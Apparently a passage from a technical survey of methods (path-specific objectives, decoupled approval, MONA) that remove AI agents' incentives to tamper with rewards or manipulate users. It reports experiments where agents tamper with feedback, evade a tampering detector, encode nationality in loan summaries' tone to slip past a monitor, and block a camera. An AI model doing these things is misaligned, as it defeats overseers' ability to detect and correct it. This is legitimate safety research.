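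$$SE_g(x, x^*; Y) = Y_x - Y_{x^*} \quad \text{in } M_g.$$

Pearl's example has three functions, $z = f_Z(x)$, $w = f_W(z, x)$ and $y = f_Y(z, w)$, and he wants only the effect that travels along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. Holding $Z$ or $W$ constant would block that very path. He instead changes what the functions receive:

$$z = f_Z(x), \qquad w = f_W(z, x^*), \qquad y = f_Y(z^*, w), \qquad \text{where } z^* = f_Z(x^*).$$

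The function for $W$ receives the new value of $Z$, while the function for $Y$ receives the old one.

### The objective and what it guarantees

Pearl's effect is a measurement, and Farquhar and colleagues turn it into something for an agent to maximise. For an action $A_t$, the designer supplies the set $G'$ of arrows that count, a default action $\bar a$ (the baseline), and a policy $\pi$ that stands in for the agent's later actions. The path-specific objective for a candidate action $a$ is

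$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}},$$

which is the amount by which $a$ changes total reward, compared with $\bar a$, through the arrows in $G'$.

To protect the delicate state, $G'$ leaves out every arrow into a later $Z$ from a present or future action or robust state. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, the remaining graph admits no instrumental control incentive on $Z$. The proof is that the only arrows still leading into a delicate state come from earlier delicate states, so no chain of arrows from $A_t$ reaches one, and the path test rules the incentive out.

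Proposition 1 also gives a simpler formula for the objective. Apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate action, it equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}(\varepsilon),$$

the ordinary total reward when the agent takes $a$ but the delicate state has the values it would have had under $\bar a$. With the arrows from actions and robust states cut, each delicate variable receives baseline values from all its parents, so it follows its baseline course. Every other variable responds to that course and to the agent's real action as usual. The constant is the reward for the baseline action itself, which does not affect the ranking of actions.

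The path-specific objective is the nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, which the definition of the incentive uses as a test and the agent now maximises. The agent takes the baseline action in the first run, where $Z$ is recorded at every step, and the candidate action in the second, where $Z$ is set to those recorded values.

Unlike the proofs for current-reward-function optimisation, the proposition does not assume that the reward function is private. Cutting the arrows into the reward function removes every path that starts with a change to it, including the path through the agent's later actions. That path gives some current-reward-function agents a motive to block corrections.

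In the toy model, where the agent either gathers a diamond or edits its reward function $\Theta$, the delicate state is $\Theta$ and the only arrow to cut is $D \to \Theta$.

| Decision | Standard reward | Score with baseline "gather" ($\Theta$ intact) | Score with baseline "edit" ($\Theta$ edited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gather | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| edit | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With gathering as the baseline, the scores are the same as with a frozen reward function, and the agent gathers. With editing as the baseline, both actions score 10, so the agent is indifferent. Proposition 1 holds in both cases because the agent cannot gain through $\Theta$, but an agent trained with the second baseline might still edit the reward function.

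### Choosing the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state $n$ steps ahead.

| Baseline | Value filled in for $Z_{t+n}$ | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | what would result from a trusted policy $\bar\pi$, starting from the present state | a simulation good enough to show how the whole system would have evolved |
| State | what a rule $\hat p$ predicts from the present state | knowledge of how the delicate state usually changes |
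| Fixed value | the present value, $z_t$ | a record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

The paper describes the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as heuristics for designers who can't simulate the system. An agent that sees only part of the state may be unable to calculate the score, but a designer who knows the hidden part still can.

The filled-in value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the path that the designer cut is restored. In the toy model, filling in $\Theta$ with its value after the agent's choice gives scores of 1 for gathering and 10 for editing, the same as the standard objective. A designer makes this mistake by recording the reward function one step after the agent acts instead of just before. Farquhar and colleagues also advise against a baseline that depends on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs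 that a learning algorithm converges would no longer apply.

Subject to that rule, the filled-in values can be wrong without restoring the incentive, because the agent gains nothing by influencing the real delicate state if it cannot influence the values that replace it. An inaccurate baseline does affect how well the agent behaves in other respects, as when editing serves as the baseline in the toy model.

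### Barging past a person

A small game illustrates the objective over several steps. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route is so slow that the ice cream is nearly worthless on arrival, and a person blocks the short route. The agent can push the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
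|---|---|---|
| Long way | reward 1, game ends | reward 1, game ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | person lands in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

The reward has no term for the person, but a standard agent barges and then takes the short way for 10 points. To measure what the designers want, Farquhar and colleagues add an "oracle" score that deducts 11 points for barging and that no agent sees in training. The method is for cases in which nobody can write the penalty down, though in a game this simple the designers could put it into the reward.

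The path-specific agent uses the fixed-value baseline. When it chooses its first move, it scores every plan as if the person will stay on the path. Barging and then taking the short way scores 0, because the path is still blocked in the scoring model. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average path-specific score | Average oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
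| Standard | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific, no slips | takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, random action 10% of the time | takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row occasionally barges by accident. The baseline is the person's position at the moment of planning, so after an accident the agent plans with the person in the river and takes the short way for 10 points. If half of its slips are barges, an accident happens in roughly one game in 20. The agent scores nearly 10 points in those games and 1 in the rest, so it averages a little above 1.4. Deducting 11 points for each accident lowers the average by a little over half a point, to an oracle score of about 0.9.

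Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. The agent does not push anyone in to clear the way, but it responds to changes that happen for other reasons. An agent that still took the long way after an accident would finish that game with an oracle score of −10 rather than −1. A penalty for changing the delicate state would instead give the agent a reason to prevent changes from any source.

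Under the fixed-value baseline, barging first and then taking the long way scores 1, the same as taking the long way at once. The agent strictly prefers going the long way at once only if delay lowers its score, for example because the designer discounts later rewards. If the agent broke the tie by barging, it would find the person in the river at the next step and collect the 10 points after all.

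The choice of baseline would matter more if the person were about to walk on anyway. If the baseline fixed the person's position at its present value, the agent would plan as if the path would stay blocked and settle for 1 point. A state baseline that accounts for pedestrians moving on would let the agent wait and collect 10 points without touching anybody.

### Why experiments cannot measure the effect

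The objective combines what the agent's real action does to the robust state with what a different action would have done to the delicate state. If the consequences last only one step, two ordinary experiments are enough to estimate it. In one, the experimenter takes the baseline action and records how often each delicate value results. In the other, the experimenter sets the delicate state by hand and measures the reward for the candidate action. With independent outside factors, Pearl's results allow the experimenter to combine them:

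$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{a, Z_{\bar a}}] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{do}(a), \mathrm{do}(z)]\; P(z \mid \mathrm{do}(\bar a)).$$

This approach generally fails over several steps. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out exactly when. In a model with independent outside factors, experiments cannot determine the effect of $X$ on $Y$ along the chosen paths if and only if there is a variable $W$ such that

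- a path of counted arrows leads from $X$ to $W$,
- a path of counted arrows leads from $W$ to $Y$, and
- another path from $W$ to $Y$ contains a cut arrow.

$W$ is called a recanting witness because it behaves as if $X$ had one value along one path and a different value along the other. In Pearl's three-function example, $Z$ is the witness.

Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Experiments cannot show how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia would need two values at once, its value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and its value without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches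 affect survival only through painkillers, so no variable needs two values.

Two invented models show why the double role causes problems. In each, an action affects a variable $W$ in a way that depends on which of three equally likely situations holds.

| Situation | Model 1: $W$ under action 0 | Model 1: $W$ under action 1 | Model 2: $W$ under action 0 | Model 2: $W$ under action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
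| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, $W$ is 1 with probability two thirds under action 0 and one third under action 1, so no experiment can distinguish them. But the action changes $W$ in all three situations in the first model and only in situation B in the second. A score that depends on the values of $W$ under both actions in the same situation can therefore differ between the models, and we cannot determine from experimental data which score is right.

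In a delicate environment with several steps, the robust state $S_1$ is a recanting witness because its two effects require different values. Its direct effect on reward must use the value that results from the agent's real action, while its effect on the later delicate state $Z_2$ must use the value that the baseline action would have produced.

Farquhar and colleagues cite the 2005 theorem but appear to state it backwards, saying that experiments fail when there is *no* such variable. Their conclusion and their example, $S_1$, agree with the original. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also gives the original version, in which an effect is identifiable if and only if the graph has no recanting witness.

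A simulator avoids the problem because it can replay a situation with the same random numbers and a different action, which reveals both values of $S_1$. Avin and colleagues also mention that experiments can identify the effect in linear models even when a witness exists. In other cases, the designer has to add assumptions or approximate the effect with one of the baselines. For an agent that learns from real people, the path-specific score is therefore a modelling choice that nobody can fully check against data.

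### Ignoring a channel

The idea predates the 2022 paper. Chris Olah suggested it and Jessica Taylor formalised it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), a short online post. Her first example is reward tampering. $C$ is the amount of reward signal, $B$ is the source code of the program that determines the signal, and the agent should maximise a utility $U(C)$ while ignoring any effect it has through $B$. She scores a distribution $d'$ over actions relative to another distribution $d$:

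$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid \mathrm{do}(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid \mathrm{do}(A'), \mathrm{do}(B)).$$

The action $A$ determines only the source code, and $A'$ determines everything else. Taylor calls $d$ optimal if, when $d$ fills in $B$, no $d'$ scores higher than $d$, so the baseline is the agent's own behaviour.

This makes the definition circular, as Taylor shows with an agent that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. $B$ is whether somebody presses the button. The utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses it, and a reward for shutting down if somebody does.

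| Action | Is the button pressed? | Actual utility | Score if $B$ = not pressed | Score if $B$ = pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button, but under Taylor's rule no single action is optimal. If the agent makes 10 paperclips, somebody presses the button, and it would then have been better to shut down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would have been better to make paperclips. The only optimal behaviour is to choose between making paperclips and shutting down at random, with equal probability. Those two actions then score 5 each, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5.

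The agent leaves the button alone, as intended. But its actual utility is 0 whichever of the two actions it takes, because each action is right only for the button state that the other action brings about. An external baseline, such as a trusted policy or the present value, avoids this circularity.

A reply to Taylor's post raises a different problem. A fair coin decides whether somebody will press the button, and the agent sees the result before choosing whether to make a paperclip or a staple. Paperclips are worth something only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it is not. The agent should therefore make a paperclip when the coin shows that the button will be pressed, and a staple otherwise. But under Taylor's objective, the agent treats the button as independent of the coin, so it always makes whichever product is worth more. It ignores evidence about whether the button will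 be pressed, as well as its own influence on the button. The three baselines of Farquhar and colleagues all start from the present state, so if that state includes the result of the coin toss, the prediction of the button under a policy or state baseline can depend on that result.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a version of the idea for agents that people need to be able to shut down. They call it causal indifference. $H$ is the human's instruction, with 0 meaning shut down, $R^N$ rewards the normal task, and $R^S$ rewards shutting down. The agent maximises

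$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

Both terms set the instruction from outside, so nothing the agent does beforehand can change it. The objective counts as path-specific because this cuts the path from the agent's first decision to the instruction. The agent must still prepare for both instructions, so it has a reason not to build helper programs that would keep running after a shutdown. The older method of utility indifference provides no such reason, because it compensates the agent for receiving a shutdown instruction, and the agent initially acts as if that instruction will never come.

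Carey and Everitt find that causal indifference gives an agent no incentive to inform the human properly. A chatbot trained this way to maximise conversation time would gain nothing by talking its user out of ending the session, but it would also gain nothing by correcting a false belief that keeps the user there.

### Earlier designs as choices of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues argue that several earlier proposals, though described in different terms, all fill in a delicate state with a value that the agent's action can affect only weakly or not at all.

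| Design | Delicate state | Source of the filled-in value | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | installed reward function | the function at the time of planning | fixed value |
| Frozen preference model | a user's preferences | a model of them, learned once and then frozen | fixed value |
| Counterfactual reward function | installed reward function | the function that a harmless policy would have led to | policy |
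| Decoupled approval | mechanism that generates the reward | a second action drawn from the agent's own policy | policy |
| Environment swapping | not singled out | other environments from a fixed pool | restricted policy |

The frozen preference model comes from Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives*, and decoupled approval comes from Uesato and colleagues. In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike proposed environment swapping to stop learning systems from benefiting from changing their users.

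In the rocks and diamonds gridworld, these agents plan differently because they use different types of baseline. An agent with a fixed baseline value tries to deliver rocks until the user corrects it, while an agent whose baseline is a policy of walking to the user can plan to deliver diamonds from the start.

Decoupled approval uses the agent's own current policy as the baseline. The agent takes one action and receives feedback on another, sampled separately from the same policy, so an action cannot improve its own feedback. As in Taylor's design, the baseline still changes with the policy during training. Farquhar and colleagues say the standard convergence results do not cover this kind of dependence on the current policy.

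Environment swapping only weakens the incentive. Krueger and colleagues move each learner to a different environment at every step, so that another learner inherits the users it has influenced. But the pool of environments is limited, so every few steps a learner returns to one it has already shaped and can benefit from its earlier influence. The environments also drift apart instead of restarting from the learner's situation at each decision. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this is why the method works poorly when an action's effects last for many steps.

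## Experiments with agents trained under these objectives

A proof that an agent has no incentive to tamper applies to agents that are optimal for their objectives, which training seldom produces. Researchers have therefore trained agents under path-specific and closely related objectives, in simulations where manipulation or tampering increases reward, and compared them with agents trained in the usual way.

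### Recommending articles to users who change

In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues used a recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built to study environment swapping. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the simulation draws some users, and a small neural network picks a type of article for each, earning a reward of 1 per click. The chance of a click depends on how much the user likes that type. Seeing an article makes users slightly fonder of its type, and clicking makes them more loyal, so users of their type turn up more often. The users' preferences are the delicate state, but their loyalty is not, since a service may reasonably win loyalty by recommending well.

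Each run lasted 2,000 steps and used 20 environments. The networks learned by gradient descent, which adjusted each network to predict clicks, and by selection, which copied the most successful networks over the least successful every 10 steps. Selection rewards manipulation, so the path-specific objective replaced the score used for selection. Gradient descent did not change.

In an invented example, recommender A has shown its users so much sport that their chance of clicking on it has risen from 30 to 40 per cent. Recommender B has left its users' preferences alone and gets clicks 35 per cent of the time. A scores higher on real clicks, so selection copies it. If the score instead uses users' initial preferences, A gets only 30 per cent and B wins.

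Farquhar and colleagues tried all three kinds of baseline. The fixed value was the users' initial preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences that would have resulted from recommending at random. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article strengthens slightly at every step. Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift of preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and the extra calculation added less than 15 per cent to training time.

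The drift in users' preferences slowed but did not stop. Even a recommender that chose articles at random shifted preferences somewhat, because these users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shifts them faster because it keeps showing people the same topic. The path-specific score removed the reward for changing users, but the recommender still showed them what they already liked, which kept changing them. The experiment measures only how far preferences moved, not whether the change was harmful. Farquhar and colleagues offer no "oracle" score like the one they used in the barging game, because they do not know how a recommender should treat users' preferences.

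Environment swapping, which moves each recommender to different users at every step, reduced preference drift early on. It slowed learning, and a recommender that has learned less shifts preferences less. But the constant change of users also acted as regularisation, which kept the networks from fitting too closely to the data they had seen. The networks became more accurate, and their users' preferences ended up drifting more than without swapping.

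### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies to the reward process itself. The supervisor gives approval rather than an ordinary reward, judging one action with its long-term consequences already taken into account. The agent can therefore choose whichever action has the highest expected approval now. Such an agent is called myopic because it does not plan for later feedback.

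Myopia alone does not remove the motive to tamper. Suppose the agent can press a button that adds 10 points to any rating the supervisor gives. If the supervisor rates the button press after it happens, the agent receives a rating 10 points too high.

In the formal model, the agent takes an action $A$ in state $s$ and asks the supervisor about a query $K$, which is also an action. The supervisor's true approval is $\delta(s, K)$. The agent receives a possibly corrupted version of it, and Uesato and colleagues assume that the corruption only adds an amount $c_{S'}$, which depends on the state $S'$ that the action led to and not on the query. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken expects the feedback

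$$\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{S'} \mid s, a].$$

Both terms depend on $a$, so a large enough corruption decides the choice. A decoupled agent draws $A$ and $K$ independently from the same policy $\pi$ and learns only about $K$. For a query $k$ it expects

$$\delta(s,k) + \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}[c_{S'} \mid s].$$

The second term is now the same for every query, so it raises all the ratings equally without changing their order. In the paper's smallest example, the agent can either do the desired thing, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0 and a corruption of 10. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's current policy tampers.

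| Action | True approval | Feedback if the agent asks about the action it took | Average feedback if it draws the query separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired | 1 | 1 | $1 + 10p$ |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | $10p$ |

The ordinary approval agent prefers tampering by 9 points. The decoupled agent prefers the desired action by 1 point, whatever the value of $p$. The supervisor only has to rate the desired action higher for ordinary reasons, and doesn't have to recognise tampering.

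For policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, the proof takes one line. The algorithm moves $\theta$ along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(K \mid s)$, multiplied by the feedback it received. Because the action and the query are independent, the expected contribution of the corruption is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{S'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(K \mid s)] = 0.$$

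The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the queries add up to 1, so changing $\theta$ cannot change their sum. Each update is therefore the same, on average, as it would have been with honest feedback. This holds at every step, including early in training, when the policy is far from optimal. The path test does not cover those early steps.

The result depends on the corruption being the same for all queries, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only for queries about themselves. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded is helpful. Suppose that, in the example above, tampering adds its 10 points only to ratings of tampering. The average feedback is then 1 for the desired action and $10p$ for tampering,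 so learning favours the desired action when $p$ is below one tenth and tampering when it is above. Uesato and colleagues suspect that self-aggrandizing actions are likewise harmless when they are rare, but they have not proved it in general. They also assume that the approval is accurate, which may be hard to achieve when a person has to judge an action that nobody took and whose results nobody saw.

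### Tampering rates in a three-dimensional world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, where the agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two movable blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading. In the main task, small apples worth 1 each are scattered around a large room, and a large apple worth 10 sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. A neural network already trained on the task with secure rewards stood in for the human supervisor. It did nothing to detect or punish tampering.

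An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed by more than 10 from the feedback the supervisor sent. Kumar and colleagues, who built REALab, say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that tampers on purpose from one that knocks a block aside while doing something else, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. The baseline agent here learned from secure rewards and so had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, but it still did so in 6 per cent of episodes.

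| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

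Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how good each action is and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With either method, switching to approval and myopia accounted for most of the fall in tampering, and decoupling removed most of the tampering that remained. The ordinary approval agent gathered apples as intended until its route took it next to a block. It then grabbed the block, threw or carried it to get an immediate jump in feedback, and went back to the task. It never walked across the room to create such an opportunity.

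Whether myopia prevents tampering depends on what counts as one action. Uesato and colleagues expect that, in practice, people would apply approval to high-level actions, such as an instruction to a lower-level controller. One such instruction could start a long sequence of movements that ends in tampering, and myopia would not prevent this.

The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The researchers trained the detector on labelled examples, and it caught every previously unseen tampering episode from a standard agent. But a new agent trained against it eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

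The numbers come from two training runs per agent, or three for the standard one, with 5,000 test episodes each. Tampering rates differed between runs by less than 3 percentage points, except for the standard agents, where they differed by up to 20. The experiment does not quite test the theorem, because Uesato and colleagues count REALab among the settings where corruption varies between queries. The method worked there anyway, although the proof doesn't explain why.

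### Tampering learned from a correlation

Uesato and colleagues analyse a separate small example in which a simple version of decoupled Q-learning can still learn to tamper, even though the query in decoupled approval has no causal influence on the corruption. This failure matters for any certificate based on causal paths.

In the two-action example, an agent might take its currently favoured action 90 per cent of the time and also ask about it 90 per cent of the time. While it favours tampering, the feedback averages 9 for queries about tampering and 10 for queries about the desired action. The estimate for the desired action therefore rises, but slowly, because few queries concern it. When it exceeds the estimate for tampering, the agent switches to the desired action, most of the corruption disappears, and the feedback for the desired action falls to about 2. Nearly every query now concerns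 the desired action, so its estimate drops at once. The estimate for tampering, which the agent now rarely updates, stays near 9, so the agent goes back to tampering.

The policy is a common cause of the action and the query, so the two are correlated over training, even though they are independent at any one step. The remedy is to make updates larger for less likely queries, which compensates for those queries being chosen less often. In 100 runs of the example with random starting estimates, Q-learning with this correction favoured the desired action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling. In REALab, removing the correction raised tampering from 12 to 19 per cent.

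The corrected and uncorrected algorithms receive identical feedback but converge to different behaviour. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the feedback function alone is not enough to determine what an algorithm optimises. Earlier analyses with causal influence diagrams assumed that the agent's utility is known. A missing path in the diagram therefore shows that the objective gives the agent no incentive to tamper, and researchers still have to show that the learning algorithm maximises that objective.

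### One step at a time, with an overseer's approval

Decoupled approval was tested in small simulated worlds in 2020. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the same combination of short-sighted optimisation and far-sighted approval on language models in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. They aim to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Such plans are hard for a supervisor to spot because each step may look harmless and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

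An ordinary agent chooses its action $a_i$ to maximise the sum of all the rewards from then on. Under MONA, the agent maximises only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The approval can come from a person, a hand-written rule, another AI model or a whole research project. It must not come from observing what the action led to.

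The paper's Theorem 3.1 applies the path test to this objective. In its notation, $s_i$ is the state that action $a_i$ affects directly.

| When the agent takes action $a_i$ | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Present state $s_i$ | control incentive | control incentive |
| Present reward, including approval | control incentive | control incentive |
| Later states $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_T$ | control incentive | none |
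| Later rewards $r_{i+1}, \dots, r_T$ | control incentive | none |

For ordinary reinforcement learning, the diagram has the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

for every later step $j$, and each of those rewards is part of what the agent maximises. The MONA agent's action still influences all the later states. But the only utility nodes in its diagram are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, and no arrows lead back to them from later steps, so the path test rules out an incentive on anything later. The theorem states that the agents "have" the other incentives in the table, although a path shows only that the diagram allows them.

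An agent trained with MONA could still gain by misleading its overseer about the current step, for example by making a human rater believe that a useless action will lead to good results. Decoupled approval is also myopic, but it protects the current step too, under its assumption about how corruption works. MONA lacks this protection, though it doesn't need the assumption. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA has to be combined with better supervision of individual steps.

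### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

The experiments gave both kinds of agent the same feedback to isolate the effect of the shorter horizon. The agents differed only in whether rewards from a later step could reinforce an earlier action.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, so a poor program could pass. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent received a lower measured reward and wrote better programs. Both agents tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement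 learning strengthened this behavior. The result held over ten random seeds. The model already solved such problems too well to show any improvement, so the researchers had to tell it in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, and they believe this prompt affected what it explored.

The second environment is about hidden reasoning. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without information about nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model was conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant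 earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model wrote approvingly of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only that word to English, the model expressed concern about how little money she had left.

Changing only the nationality sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change had no effect on the MONA agent, which scored about as well as is possible without that information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinarily trained model kept hiding it. They suspect the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before this training.

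The gridworld Camera Dropbox comes closest to reward tampering. An agent has two boxes and is supposed to push one of them into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode doesn't end after the first delivery and the agent can deliver both boxes. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5, and delivering the second box increases the total reward whenever there is time to do it.

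For this environment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's policy exactly instead of training a neural network, so they had an optimal agent, which is the kind the theory covers. They based the approval on the value each state would have under a policy that behaves as intended. The MONA agent delivered one box and did not block the camera. When they let the agent optimise over more steps, it began to block the camera.

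They then added random noise to the approval to simulate an overseer with poor foresight. A fully myopic agent with noisy approval often failed to deliver anything and needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some horizon without blocking the camera, but a designer would have to find that horizon.

In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes by hiding their price limits in the size of an opening bid, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Because the ordinarily trained agents ended up behaving well, the experiment couldn't show that MONA helps.

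### Approval that depends on outcomes

The theorem assumes that no arrow leads from later states to the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when one does. In the loan environment, they replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run in which a frozen copy of a model read the summary and made the loan decision. The quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was still optimising a single step and no longer had a future self to coordinate with, but it learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary because the tone influenced the frozen model.

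The path test leads to the same conclusion. Freezing the decision-maker only stopped it from adapting. The frozen model is still a chance node between the summary and the approval, so a path runs from the agent's action through the summary and the decision to the reward.

The paper ranks ways of constructing approval from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at its approval | What the agent can still exploit |
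|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself after this action | Very little, but the agent is limited to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Plans that the overseer wrongly thinks are good |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees and does not mention |
| Finishes the task itself and scores the result | Hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
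| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | Almost any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and scores the result | Everything, because this is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used approval of the second kind. In the third row, traders in a prediction market on the loan decisions might notice the coded nationality, correctly predict a high score and bid the price up. The overseer would then reward the code without knowing it existed.

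### What short sight costs

In theory, a MONA agent that chooses the best single action at each step follows the best overall plan if the approval equals the value of the next state to an agent that acts optimally from there. If the approval instead reflects the next state's value to a human expert, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward, because it picks each action assuming the expert will take over afterwards. It can therefore outperform an agent that only imitates the expert.

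Overseers approve of what looks promising to them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder, and an overseer judging it in advance would probably have rated it poorly. A MONA agent will tend to miss brilliant plans that nobody understands, for the same reason that it misses harmful ones. In 2025 the researchers advised against training the systems of the time this way, because reward hacking by those systems could still do only limited harm, which developers could usually detect and correct.

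They also state that the theorem does not rule out all multi-step hacks. The first step of a hack may earn approval for an unrelated reason, and the agent can then finish the hack in a single step. A longer horizon also does not always bring more reward. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the best path over two steps is the worst over three.

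In an independent follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested whether the method still works when the approval is learned. In the original team's released data on neural-network agents, the ordinary agent ended up blocking the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and the MONA agent in none. Heath checked these figures but did not repeat the training runs. He then replaced the ideal approval with the difference between the outputs of two trained classifiers, one estimating the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belongs to a hack.

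None of these agents learned to hack, but they barely learned the intended task either. The best of them behaved as intended in 11.9 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent for MONA with ideal approval. Heath attributes the poor performance to short training, since his runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps and the original runs about a million. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole has had little chance to learn to block a camera first, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. His classifiers also needed labelled examples of hacking to learn from, although MONA was attractive because it should work even when nobody can recognise the hack.

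## What an agent without the incentive may still do

A certificate shows that an agent cannot get more reward by influencing its reward process. The agent may still change that process as a side effect, just as someone who cuts across a lawn every morning wears a path into the grass without wanting one. For example, it may damage its reward function while carrying out a plan that is good for other reasons.

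### A shortcut that overwrites the reward function

In the toy model, the agent either gathers one diamond or edits its reward function so that it always returns 10. Suppose it has a third action, shortcut, which delivers two diamonds but accidentally overwrites the reward function with the edited version.

| Decision | Diamonds $S$ | Function afterwards | Standard reward | Reward with $\Theta$ frozen at intact |
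|---|---|---|---|---|
| gather | 1 | intact | 1 | 1 |
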